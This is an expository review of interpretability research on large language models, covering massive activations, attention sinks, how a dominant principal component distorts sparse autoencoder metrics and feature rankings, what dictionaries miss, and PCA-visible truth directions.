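Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B. In a middle layer they found at most four very large values among roughly 40,000 activations. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They call a value a massive activation if it exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B these values always appear in the same two units, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The values arise suddenly in layer 2 and stay nearly constant until the last few layers.

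To find out whether the model needs these values, the researchers changed them and measured perplexity, the standard score for how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes at position $i$, its perplexity over $N$ tokens is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in 50 would have a perplexity of 50. LLaMA2-7B had a perplexity of 5.47 on Wikipedia articles. When the researchers set the massive activations to zero, perplexity became too large to compute, but when they set each one to its average over many texts, perplexity was still 5.47. The model therefore needs these activations to predict well, but they don't have to vary from one text to another.

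The values are nearly constant, but they create a great deal of variance because only a few tokens have them. We can estimate how much with the formula for rare features, $p(1-p)\lVert d\rVert^2$. Suppose a layer has 4,000 units, each with an ordinary variance of 0.25, for a total of 1,000. If one token in a hundred has an extra 2,500 in one unit, this adds $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 2{,}500^2$, or about 62,000. That unit then holds 98% of the layer's variance, even though the value is rare, because the formula squares its size.

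Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved a related result for squared activity measured from zero rather than from the mean. If the first token's vector has squared length $M$ and the squared lengths of the other vectors add up to $R$, some direction holds at least $M/(M+R)$ of the total. They also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B. When they removed one early block's contribution to the first token, the massive activation never formed, and the activity stayed spread over many more directions.

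### Attention sinks

Massive activations are closely connected to attention, the mechanism by which a token's vector takes in information from earlier tokens. Each layer has several attention heads. For every token, a head distributes weights over that token and the earlier ones. The weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero, even when none of these tokens has useful information. In that case, much of the weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call a token that attracts attention regardless of its content an attention sink. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues explain that heads collect almost nothing from a sink, so attending to it effectively switches a head off.

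Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how this happens in models from the Llama and Qwen families:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This pushes its vector towards a particular direction.
2. An early block greatly amplifies vectors that point in that direction, which produces the massive activations.
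3. Residual connections carry the values through the middle layers.
4. Before each attention step, the model rescales every vector to a standard length. The huge values then crowd out everything else in the first token's vector, so it looks almost the same in every text and makes a reliable target for attention.
5. One or more late blocks add values of the opposite sign, which cancel the massive activations.

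In each of seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced massive activations when placed at the first position. Full stops and line breaks can also produce them later in a text, because these tokens attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

Researchers still disagree about the details. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also describes the values as emerging abruptly in one layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes them to a single unit in the input to one block. It reports that an assumption behind an earlier explanation approximately holds in only one of six models.

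None of these accounts implies that a model needs massive activations to predict text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different designs. Changing how the model rescales its vectors cut the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, and perplexity fell slightly, from 10.1 to between 9.8 and 10.0. Giving attention heads a switch that depends on the current vector had a similar effect. The dominant direction is therefore a by-product of common design choices, and a future model with a different design might not have one.

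### Up to 99.9% of the variance

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, applied PCA to middle-layer activations from ten language models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The models were reading Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The first principal component held about 70% of the variance in Gemma-2-9B, at least 93% in seven of the models, and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

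For Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers, they measured the first component's share at every layer and compared it with three untrained copies:

| Point in the network | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings (input) | 5.0% | 4.5–4.9% |
| Layer 0 | 9.8% | 4.4–4.6% |
| Layer 1 | 21.0% | 4.2–4.9% |
| Layer 2 | 59.4% | 3.9–5.0% |
| Layers 3–7 | 90.8–93.3% | 3.7–4.9% |
| Layer 8 | 87.3% | 4.1–4.5% |
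| Layer 9 | 78.1% | 4.1–4.6% |
| Layer 10 | 45.4% | 4.0–4.5% |
| Layer 11 | 64.0% | 4.1–4.4% |
| After final normalisation | 6.0% | 3.9–4.1% |

The untrained copies have no dominant direction, so the model acquires it during training. In layer 3, the second principal component holds 0.8% of the variance. A PCA plot of that layer would therefore show a few tokens far from the rest, which would form a small clump regardless of their content.

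The final normalisation rescales every token's vector to a similar length, so no token can dominate through size alone. The toy experiments measured the activity that feeds directly into the outputs. In a language model, that is the activity after the final normalisation, where the first component holds only 6% of the variance. The extreme concentration occurs in the middle layers, which have no close counterpart in the toy perceptrons.

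One might expect to solve the problem by leaving out the first token. Delisle and Tan tried this and recalculated the components:

| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no start marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token stops one direction from holding most of the variance in GPT-2, and in Llama as people normally run it, with a special marker at the start of each text. Without that marker, dropping Llama's first token barely helps, presumably because massive activations then also appear at later tokens. In Qwen and Pythia, later tokens keep the direction dominant even after the first token is dropped.

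The shares also depend on the length of the texts. In a separate test on Pythia-160M, the first component held 88% of the variance in passages of 128 tokens, 67% in passages of 512, and 33% in texts joined into stretches of 2,049 tokens. First tokens make up a smaller fraction of longer passages. A figure such as 99.9% therefore applies to a model on a particular set of texts, and it might be lower for the long documents that people often give these models.

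### What a high score can hide

A dominant component makes it hard to judge how well a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds a model's activity. Researchers usually report the share of variance that the rebuilt activations explain, or equivalently the share $U$ that they leave unexplained. Let $w$ be the first component's share of the total variance. The other components are perpendicular to it, so the squared errors add up:

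$$U_{\text{total}} = w\,U_{\text{first}} + (1-w)\,U_{\text{rest}}.$$

SAEs rebuild the first component almost perfectly, because an error there would be very costly in training. With $U_{\text{first}}$ close to zero, the equation becomes

$$\frac{U_{\text{rest}}}{U_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

Delisle and Tan call this ratio the dominance factor. Multiplying the reported error by it gives the error in everything outside the first component. Across nine models, the approximation was accurate to within 0.2%.

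| Model | First component's share | Variance explained by the SAE | Unexplained outside the first component | Dominance factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% | 3.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.1% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | about 890 |

In Qwen, all the components other than the first hold about 0.11% of the variance combined. Missing 33% of that adds only 0.04% to the total error, so the SAE can still explain 99.96% of the total variance. An SAE that reconstructed only the first component would score 99.89%. Ranking by total variance explained also reverses the order of some models compared with ranking by how well their SAEs reconstruct the other components. Qwen's SAE has the highest score in the table but reconstructs the other components worst.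 Gemma's SAE misses less of those components than Qwen's, Llama's or Pythia's, despite having the lowest score.

How much this affects published SAEs depends on how their makers prepared the activations. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 first rescale every token's vector, which brings the ratio of the two errors down to about 1.03. For Qwen Scope, a set of SAEs for a newer Qwen model, the median ratio was 98.8 on all tokens. When Delisle and Tan left out the 0.8% of tokens with extreme values, it fell to about 1.03 in the early and middle layers. Qwen Scope's makers had also excluded such tokens from training. Many existing SAEs therefore avoid most of the problem, but the reported score is misleading if calculated on raw activations.

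### Important directions that do not recur

Researchers often rank an SAE's directions by setting each direction's entry to zero in turn, letting the language model continue from the rebuilt activations, and measuring how much worse its predictions become. Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs per model that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. When comparing two SAEs, they counted a direction in one as shared if the other contained a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

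In GPT-2, about 47% of all directions recurred in another run, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important ones did. Three of the Pythia models and Qwen showed the same pattern. If importance reflected something real about the model, the most important directions should recur most often. In the two Gemma models, where the first component is less dominant, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

The cause is that an SAE can rebuild the first component in many equally good ways. Suppose a token's activity is (12, 0), where the first number is the first component. One direction, (1, 0), can rebuild it with an entry of 12. So can two tilted directions, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an entry of 10:

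$$10\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 10\,(0.6,\ -0.8) = (12,\ 0).$$

The sideways parts cancel. In another run, the pair might tilt into a third dimension instead. Its directions would have a cosine similarity of only 0.36 with those of the first pair, so they would not count as shared.

The example also shows why such directions seem so important. Removing one of the pair leaves (6, 8), which has only half the original first component and a large sideways value that the original activity did not contain. In four models, Delisle and Tan removed only the sideways parts of the top 50 directions, one direction at a time, and this reproduced 88–100% of the average damage. The ranking therefore largely measured how much each removal disrupted the cancellation.

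These SAEs use the TopK rule, which keeps the 64 largest entries for each token and does not penalise their size. The standard SAE penalises the sum of the entries, which would be 20 for the tilted pair and 12 for the single direction. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, sharing among the top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%. SAEs with the standard penalty shared 95–100% of their top 50 in every model tested. The instability therefore depends on the training objective as well as the language model.

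Delisle and Tan's main remedy is to subtract the first component before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstructed activations afterwards. In the affected models, top-50 sharing rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In Qwen, the unexplained share of the remaining variance fell from 33.0% to 21.8%. Most of the dictionary is no more stable than before, and other limits of SAEs remain. With an existing SAE, one can instead drop from the ranking any direction noticeably aligned with the first component. This removes less than 4% of the directions and makes the top 50 about as stable as retraining does.

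In a grammar test, the researchers edited five of the top 50 directions to make a model switch between "is" and "are", as if the subject had changed from singular to plural. An edit counted as a failure if changing another noun in the sentence also switched the verb. With the original ranking, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. After the researchers excluded directions aligned with the first component, the success rate rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. These rates are modest, but they show that a dominant direction can hide a grammatical property that the model uses, even when the dictionary contains directions for that property.

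### Removing the top direction, and keeping only the top ones

The first component holds very little information about content. Delisle and Tan trained simple classifiers to recognise the sentiment, topic or emotion of a text from its average activations. Across eight models, the classifiers were 79–86% accurate with the full activations, and removing the first component changed their accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. With the first component alone, they were 38–40% accurate, compared with roughly 35% for guessing.

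The models nonetheless need this component. Delisle and Tan replaced its value at every token, either with its overall average, which removes all its variation, or with its average for that position in the text. Their results convert to these perplexities:

| Model | Unchanged | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 51 | 113 | 51 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 100 | 13 |
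| Gemma-2-9B | 16 | 22 | 16 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 23 | 40 | 27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 13 | 4,640 | 85 |

A value that depends only on position works as well as the original in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen and Pythia, probably because massive activations there also occur at tokens such as full stops, whose positions vary. The text can therefore influence which tokens have the signal, even though the signal is nearly constant.

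Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, did roughly the opposite experiment. He kept only the top principal components of GPT-2's activity in blocks 3 to 8 and discarded the rest:

| Directions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| All 768 | 100% | 47 |

Perplexity was three times its normal value even when about 99.9% of the variance was retained. This fits the dominance factor, since the missing 0.1% or so can be a substantial share of the variance outside the first component.

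Salfati is the only author, works at a company, and tested on 16 passages, so his paper is best treated as secondary evidence. He also didn't compare keeping the top eight directions with keeping eight others. Removing 760 of the 768 directions would probably ruin the predictions whichever eight remained, so the result shows that the top eight are not enough, but not that they matter less than others.

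His other arguments are weaker. In the larger model Mistral 7B, he reports that the 128 directions with the most variance overlap by only 4% with the 128 that best predict the model's final activity. But two random sets of that size in 4,096 dimensions would overlap by about 3% on a common measure. He also defines importance as variance multiplied by the model's sensitivity to a direction, and finds that sensitivity is roughly equal across directions. Importance would then be as concentrated as variance, which contradicts his conclusion that importance is spread broadly.

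### Not a crowd of easy features

These results strongly support the warning drawn from the toy experiments that variance is a poor guide to importance. But most of the variance in these models comes from a nearly constant signal that helps attention work. The results therefore don't confirm the explanation behind the conjecture, that many easy features, each useful for prediction, together hide the complex ones.

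This is arguably still a case of an easy feature swamping others, since "this is the first token" is a very easy property of the input. But it is one feature rather than hundreds, and researchers can remove it with a single subtraction. It also hides simple properties along with complex ones. How common the current token is in ordinary text is a simple property, and Delisle and Tan could predict it very well from the activations without the first component ($R^2$ of 0.92–0.94) but hardly at all from the first component alone (at most 0.014).

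After the first component is removed, the remaining variance is spread across many components. Delisle and Tan found that the next 64 components together left 34% of this remaining variance unexplained in the smallest Pythia model and 74% in the largest. The main problem with a two-dimensional plot of it would therefore be crowding.

Whether complex features are worse off than simple ones within that remainder is a separate matter, and neither Delisle and Tan nor Salfati sorted features by complexity. No published study appears to have ranked a language model's features by both complexity and variance explained. Two come close:

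- *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) follows directions through the training of Pythia models, using a relative of the SAE that fits several checkpoints at once. Early directions respond to particular tokens, while later ones respond to abstract grammatical categories. The study ranks directions by their effect on the model's output rather than by their variance.
- *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) reports that "feature complexity" rises as models acquire linguistic abilities. It uses the term for the number of dimensions that a whole set of representations occupies, so it doesn't compare one feature with another.

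The small transformers that Lampinen and colleagues trained on letters, brackets and sentences therefore remain the closest evidence, and the ranking of features in them varied with the task and the part of the network. Repeating those measurements in a large model would require removing the first component beforehand. Otherwise, any feature of Qwen's middle layer that is unrelated to that component would explain at most about 0.1% of the variance, whether simple or complex.

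## What sparse autoencoders recover and what they miss

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) seems to avoid the main weakness of a plot. It lists its directions one by one, so a researcher can inspect the ten-thousandth as easily as the first. Researchers found directions for whiskers and insect legs this way in the similar ImageNet dictionary.

But a direction has to get into the dictionary before anyone can inspect it, and which directions get in depends on the training loss.

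### A direction for functions that add

The best-known evidence that large dictionaries contain abstract features comes from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million directions.

One direction in the smallest dictionary was active on the names of functions that add numbers. In a short program, it was active on the name "bar" if the program defined bar as the sum of two inputs, but not if it defined bar as their product. It was also active if bar called another function that added, but not if bar called one that multiplied.

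The name "bar" alone doesn't reveal any of this, so the model has to look up the function's definition, and sometimes a second function's definition. In that respect the feature is much more like the odd-or-even sum in the toy networks than like the copied bit. To test whether the direction affects the model's answers, the researchers gave the model a program that multiplies 1 by 2 and set the direction to five times its highest normal value. The model answered 3 instead of 2 and explained that the function returned a sum.

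An unsupervised method can therefore find a complex feature in both a large language model and an image classifier. But we can't infer from one success how many similar features are missing from the dictionary. The model may also represent this feature strongly, in which case we learn little from finding it about features that are represented weakly.

### What a direction saves

Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2024 that SAEs are likely to share older methods' bias toward high-variance features. SAE training reduces squared error, and leaving out a high-variance feature adds more of it than leaving out a low-variance one. They presented this bias as a likely consequence of the loss, not as an experimental result.

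A short calculation shows how the bias would work. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the activations whenever it is active, which happens with probability $p$. If the SAE has no direction for it, the squared error is $a^2$ each time, or $a^2p$ on average. Adding a direction could reduce the average error by at most this amount.

The sparsity penalty reduces the saving. If the SAE gives the direction a value of $z$, the loss for that input is $(a-z)^2 + \lambda z$, which is lowest at $z = a - \lambda/2$. The average saving is then

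$$p\left(a - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 \quad \text{if } a > \frac{\lambda}{2}, \text{ and zero otherwise.}$$

| Feature | Length $a$ | Probability $p$ | Saving without a penalty | Saving with $\lambda = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and common | 10 | 1% | 1 | 0.81 |
| Strong and rare | 10 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 0.0081 |
| Weak and common | 1 | 1% | 0.01 | 0 |
| Weak and rare | 1 | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0 |

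Without a sparsity penalty, making a feature ten times weaker shrinks the reduction in loss from representing it as much as making it a hundred times rarer. With the penalty, weakening the feature shrinks that reduction even more. If the feature's length is below $\lambda/2$, representing it doesn't reduce the loss at all, however common it is, and enlarging the dictionary wouldn't change that. A larger dictionary may eventually include a rare feature above this length, because representing it still reduces the loss.

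SAEs that use the TopK rule have no penalty and so no such threshold. But they keep only the largest values on each token, which means a weak feature can still be dropped. The dictionary may then contain a direction for that feature that is rarely active when the feature is present.

Real features overlap, and one direction can partly cover several of them, so the calculation describes only a tendency. It also has no term for complexity, so it puts a complex feature at a disadvantage only if the feature is rare or the model represents it weakly, as the perceptrons did.

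### When complexity itself could matter

The calculation assumes that each feature has a single direction. In the toy networks, the activity related to the hard feature could spread over as many as 15. Suppose a feature's activity still has a total length of $a$ but is divided evenly among $m$ perpendicular directions, so that each gets $a/\sqrt{m}$. If the SAE pays the penalty on every direction separately, the saving each time the feature is active is

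$$m\left(\frac{a}{\sqrt{m}} - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^2 = \left(a - \frac{\lambda\sqrt{m}}{2}\right)^2,$$

as long as each part is longer than $\lambda/2$. With $a = 10$ and $\lambda = 2$, the saving is 81 for one direction, 25 for 25 directions and zero for 100. The total amount of activity is the same in all three cases.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) mathematically models the text a language model produces when it reasons step by step. The text combines a simple cue, such as the recurring word "wait", with a high-dimensional part that varies with the wording and the way the reasoning divides into steps. The paper proves that, in this mathematical model, the sparsity penalty suppresses the high-dimensional part, so the cue alone can account for much of the difference between reasoning and other text. A researcher could then mistake a direction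 that represents "wait" for one that represents reasoning.

This is the most direct theoretical reason to expect SAEs to miss complex features because they are complex. However, the proof treats the high-dimensional part as random variation and analyses an idealised objective rather than a trained SAE. If the same patterns keep recurring, a dictionary can include one direction per pattern and activate only one at a time, so the sparsity penalty applies only to that direction. For example, 16 directions could cover the 16 patterns of four bits. The argument is therefore strongest for computations whose internal activity rarely repeats.

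### Rare concepts and larger dictionaries

Most of the experimental evidence on what SAEs miss concerns rare features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found directions for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

To study this more systematically, they chose 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods). Each concept had a single, fairly unambiguous name, so they could count how often it appeared in text similar to the SAE's training data. Frequent concepts almost always had their own directions, and larger dictionaries also covered rarer concepts. The chance that a dictionary included a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of working directions in the dictionary.

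In the 34-million-direction dictionary, about 65% of the directions were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million working directions. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with roughly a billion working directions, not just a billion in total.

These results fit the calculation above if the concepts have similar lengths and differ mainly in $p$. They are weak evidence about complexity, because recognising the name of a chemical element is easy. A missing direction also doesn't mean that the information is lost, since directions for "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" could together identify New York City.

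### Spending many directions on one feature

A larger dictionary may not cover rarer features at all if training uses the extra directions for something else. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat SAE training as a problem of dividing $N$ directions among features. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ directions, the total loss is

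$$\sum_i p_i L_i(n_i), \qquad \sum_i n_i = N,$$

where $L_i$ is the loss that remains on that feature. For simple on-or-off features of equal length, one direction each is enough. The best dictionary then covers the $N$ most common features.

Some features take a continuous range of values along a curve, such as a circle. Two directions span a circle's plane, but an SAE can't give a direction a negative value, and its training loss penalizes using several directions at once. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on points around a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly as they added directions, each covering a shorter arc. An SAE could use dozens of directions on the circle before the loss stopped improving.

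Suppose a curved feature is active on 10% of tokens and its remaining loss with $n$ directions is $n^{-0.1}$. Ignoring the penalty, the thousandth direction for this feature reduces the average loss by about 0.000005. The first direction for an on-or-off feature of length 1 would reduce the loss by less than that if the feature appears less than once in 200,000 tokens. Training would therefore add another direction for the common feature before it added any for the rare one.

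In one simulation, only the most common feature was curved, and an SAE with 100 million directions discovered just 3 million features. The researchers leave open whether real SAEs miss features this way, because that depends on the shapes and frequencies of features in real models, which nobody knows well. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss soon stopped improving, which would leave the remaining directions free for other features. Curved features can also be simple, as a colour's hue would be if it formed a circle, so this too is mainly a problem for rare features.

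### The unexplained remainder

Another way to look for missing features is to examine what an SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers often call dark matter. Delisle and Tan found that the amount of dark matter is easy to underestimate when one component holds most of the variance.

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They left out the first 200 tokens of every text so that the massive activation at the first token could not dominate their results. For each remaining token, they subtracted the SAE's reconstruction from the original activations to get an error vector, then fitted a linear regression to predict this vector from the original activations.

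If the dictionary lacks a direction for a feature, the error contains that feature's contribution, and a linear regression should recover some of it. The regression predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Errors were less predictable for larger dictionaries, as expected if some of the predictable part came from features that only the larger dictionaries had learned.

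In the middle layers, by contrast, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size when dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active directions per token was fixed. When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE for the unpredictable part rebuilt it less accurately and produced directions that were harder to interpret. Even so, both parts worsened the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

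So a larger dictionary would probably recover some of the missing features, but not everything an SAE misses. The unpredictable part also seems to contain fewer unlearned features of the ordinary linear kind, so we can't assume it consists of complex features swamped by simple ones. Engels and colleagues did not sort the missing features by complexity, but they found that the largest SAEs mostly made their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. Those tokens would be a sensible place to start looking for complex features that dictionaries keep missing.

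### Good scores and unreliable directions

An SAE can also reconstruct activations accurately before its directions have stabilized. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of activation data with reference versions trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the directions closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, though by 50 million the reconstruction quality was already very close to the reference's. Some of the mismatch may be random variation between training runs, but a plateau in reconstruction quality doesn't guarantee that the features have stabilized.

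An SAE can also learn a feature's direction without detecting the feature. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network to compress 32 features into eight dimensions, and the network kept 22 of the features. Bal then checked whether an SAE had a direction closely aligned with each of the 22, and whether that direction was active when the feature was present. In a well-trained SAE, two of the 22 matching directions were never active when their feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one.

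One cause is that the toy network stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions. The usual alignment test ignores sign, so a direction for one feature counts as a match for both. But an SAE's values can't be negative, so that direction is active for only one of them. Bal, an independent researcher, tested 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2. Only seven passed the alignment test, and one of those had an inactive direction. Seven concepts are too few to estimate how common the problem is in language models.

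### Comparisons with supervised probes

To measure how much information SAEs lose, researchers can compare them with probes trained on labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, describe two large comparisons from 2025:

- Kantamneni and colleagues used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that received an SAE's values did no better than ones that received Gemma-2-9B's original activations. This was also true when examples were scarce, labels were noisy or one answer was much more common than the other.
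- Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma-2-2B. Four simpler methods detected the concepts better than the SAE did. One was logistic regression on the activations, and another was simply asking a language model whether the concept was present.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team deprioritized SAEs after these results. Peng and colleagues point out that an SAE's version of the activations can't contain more information than the originals, so a probe on the originals has a built-in advantage. They also argue that both studies tested concepts the researchers had specified in advance, whereas SAEs are most useful for finding concepts nobody has specified. For example, researchers have used SAEs to look for properties of headlines that predict how many people click.

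This is a good defence of SAEs, and it applies to swamping, since a probe can reveal a hidden feature only if someone already suspects it is there. However, an SAE that finds some unknown concepts may still miss the weak ones. A fairer test for swamping would use probes to identify features that a model definitely represents, sort them by strength, frequency and complexity, and count how many of each kind have a direction in the SAE's dictionary.

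### Training on the model's predictions

If squared error is the problem, the obvious remedy is to replace it. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs to preserve a language model's predictions instead of its activations. They put the SAE's output in place of a layer's activations, ran the rest of the model, and compared its predictions with the original ones. The loss was

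$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{y}, y) + \phi \lVert z \rVert_1,$$

where $y$ and $\hat{y}$ are the predictions before and after the replacement, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much they differ, and $\phi$ sets the weight of the sparsity penalty. The language model itself did not change during this training.

With this loss, a weak feature that strongly affects the output is worth keeping. In the two-output toy network, leaving out either feature would reduce one output to chance, so keeping the hard feature would lower the loss about as much as keeping the easy one. The penalty would even slightly favour the hard feature, because its shorter vector needs a smaller value. Rare features would not benefit, since an error that occurs on few inputs still adds little to the average loss.

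One risk is that the SAE preserves the predictions by a different route through the later layers from the one the model normally uses. To prevent this, Braun and colleagues trained a third version that also had to keep the activations in later layers close to the originals. They compared the three on layer 6 of GPT-2:

| What the SAE had to preserve | Active directions per token | Directions in use | Increase in prediction loss |
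|---|---|---|---|
| This layer's activations | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Predictions | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Predictions and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The SAEs trained on predictions reached a similar or smaller loss with about half as many active directions, or fewer. The standard SAE therefore used many directions for activity that had little effect on the output. In an automated test, the third version's directions were at least as easy to interpret as the standard SAE's.

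Braun and colleagues made a UMAP plot of layer 10 directions from a standard SAE and from the third version. One region had 593 directions from the standard SAE and only two from the other. All of them pointed away from the first principal component, which is almost exactly the direction of the massive activation at the first token. Replacing this component's value at every later token with a value from other text changed the model's predictions less than doing the same to any other of the first 30 components. The standard SAE still reconstructed the component accurately at later tokens, where it had little effect on predictions, while the third version reconstructed it accurately only at the first token.

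This is the best direct evidence that squared error can fill a dictionary with directions for high-variance activity that hardly matters. It doesn't show that the freed space went to complex features, because the researchers compared the SAEs only by sparsity, prediction loss and interpretability. The method also made training take two to three and a half times as long, and SAEs trained on predictions alone found quite different directions when the random seed changed. The third version was more stable, but its extra term is a squared error on later layers, which could bring back some of the original bias.

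### Selecting directions by attribution

A less drastic remedy keeps the usual loss and uses the model's predictions only to decide which directions to retain. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) starts from an SAE with nested dictionaries. The smallest dictionary has to reconstruct the activations on its own, so it tends to learn broad, frequent features, and the larger ones add detail.

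They scored the directions in the smallest dictionary by estimating how much each affects the model's loss in predicting the next token. If $z_j$ is a direction's value, $d_j$ is the direction itself and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, the score for a token is

$$\lvert z_j \, (g \cdot d_j) \rvert.$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the activations, so a small value can still get a high score if the model is sensitive to that direction. The researchers kept the smallest group of directions that accounted for 90% of the total score, fixed the part of the SAE that detects them, and retrained everything else. After seven rounds on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, 197 directions were in both of the last two selections. SAEs trained around this core did better on several standard benchmarks.

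The procedure is more likely to keep weak but influential directions, although it can only choose among those that reconstruction has already found. It also disfavors rare features, because Martin-Linares and Ling combined the scores across tokens by taking the 99th percentile, which gives a total score of zero to any direction active on fewer than 1% of the sampled tokens. The procedure produces a stable set of common, useful directions, but finding features that earlier dictionaries missed is a different goal.

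### Decomposing weights

A third remedy is to analyse the network's weights instead of its activations. Researchers try to split the weights into components that add up to the original weights, so that only a few components are needed to process any one input. They can judge whether a component is needed for an input by removing that component and checking the effect on the output.

This approach doesn't rank features by how much the activations vary. Its components must add up to all the weights, so it can't omit a computation entirely, as an SAE can when it leaves a feature in its reconstruction error. But it could still merge a rare computation with a common one, and the rare one would go unnoticed. Early demonstrations in 2025 used small networks whose workings the researchers largely knew in advance. Recovering a known computation is a necessary first test, but it is much easier than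 finding an unexpected complex feature in a large language model.

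## Complex properties that stand out in language models

In several studies of large language models, an abstract property was what stood out most in the models' internal activity, and PCA or a subtraction was enough to reveal it. These cases are the strongest evidence against treating the extrapolation as a general rule. Lampinen and colleagues nearly stated such a rule in 2025, writing that representation biases seem to be "a fairly general phenomenon of feature learning".

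### True and false statements

The best-known case is truth. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave simple statements to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-2. Each dataset followed one template, such as placing a city in a country, translating a Spanish word or comparing two numbers. Some templates added "not" or joined two city statements with "and" or "or". They recorded the model's activations at the full stop ending each statement (in layer 15 of the 13-billion-parameter model, for example) and ran PCA on the activations for each dataset.

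In the two larger models, the first two principal components clearly separated true statements from false ones. The false city statements name each country about as often as the true ones do, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be true than any other, and the model has to combine the city with the country. Truth also differs from how probable the text is. Among the city statements with "not", the largest model tended to assign lower probabilities to the true ones, with a correlation of −0.63.

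Truth becomes more complex when a dataset mixes a template with its opposite, such as "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". Whether a statement is true then depends on two simpler properties, whether x exceeds y and which of the two words the sentence uses. Changing either one flips the answer, as in XOR. The three models differed on this mixture:

| Model | What the plot separated |
|---|---|
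| 7 billion parameters | Surface details, such as whether the statement contains "eighty" |
| 13 billion | Whether x exceeds y, so true "larger" statements fell on the same side as false "smaller" ones |
| 70 billion | Truth |

The XOR-like property was visible only in the largest model. If larger models mainly added simple features that hide complex ones, we would expect the property to be less visible in larger models. However, three models from one family are only weak evidence of a trend.

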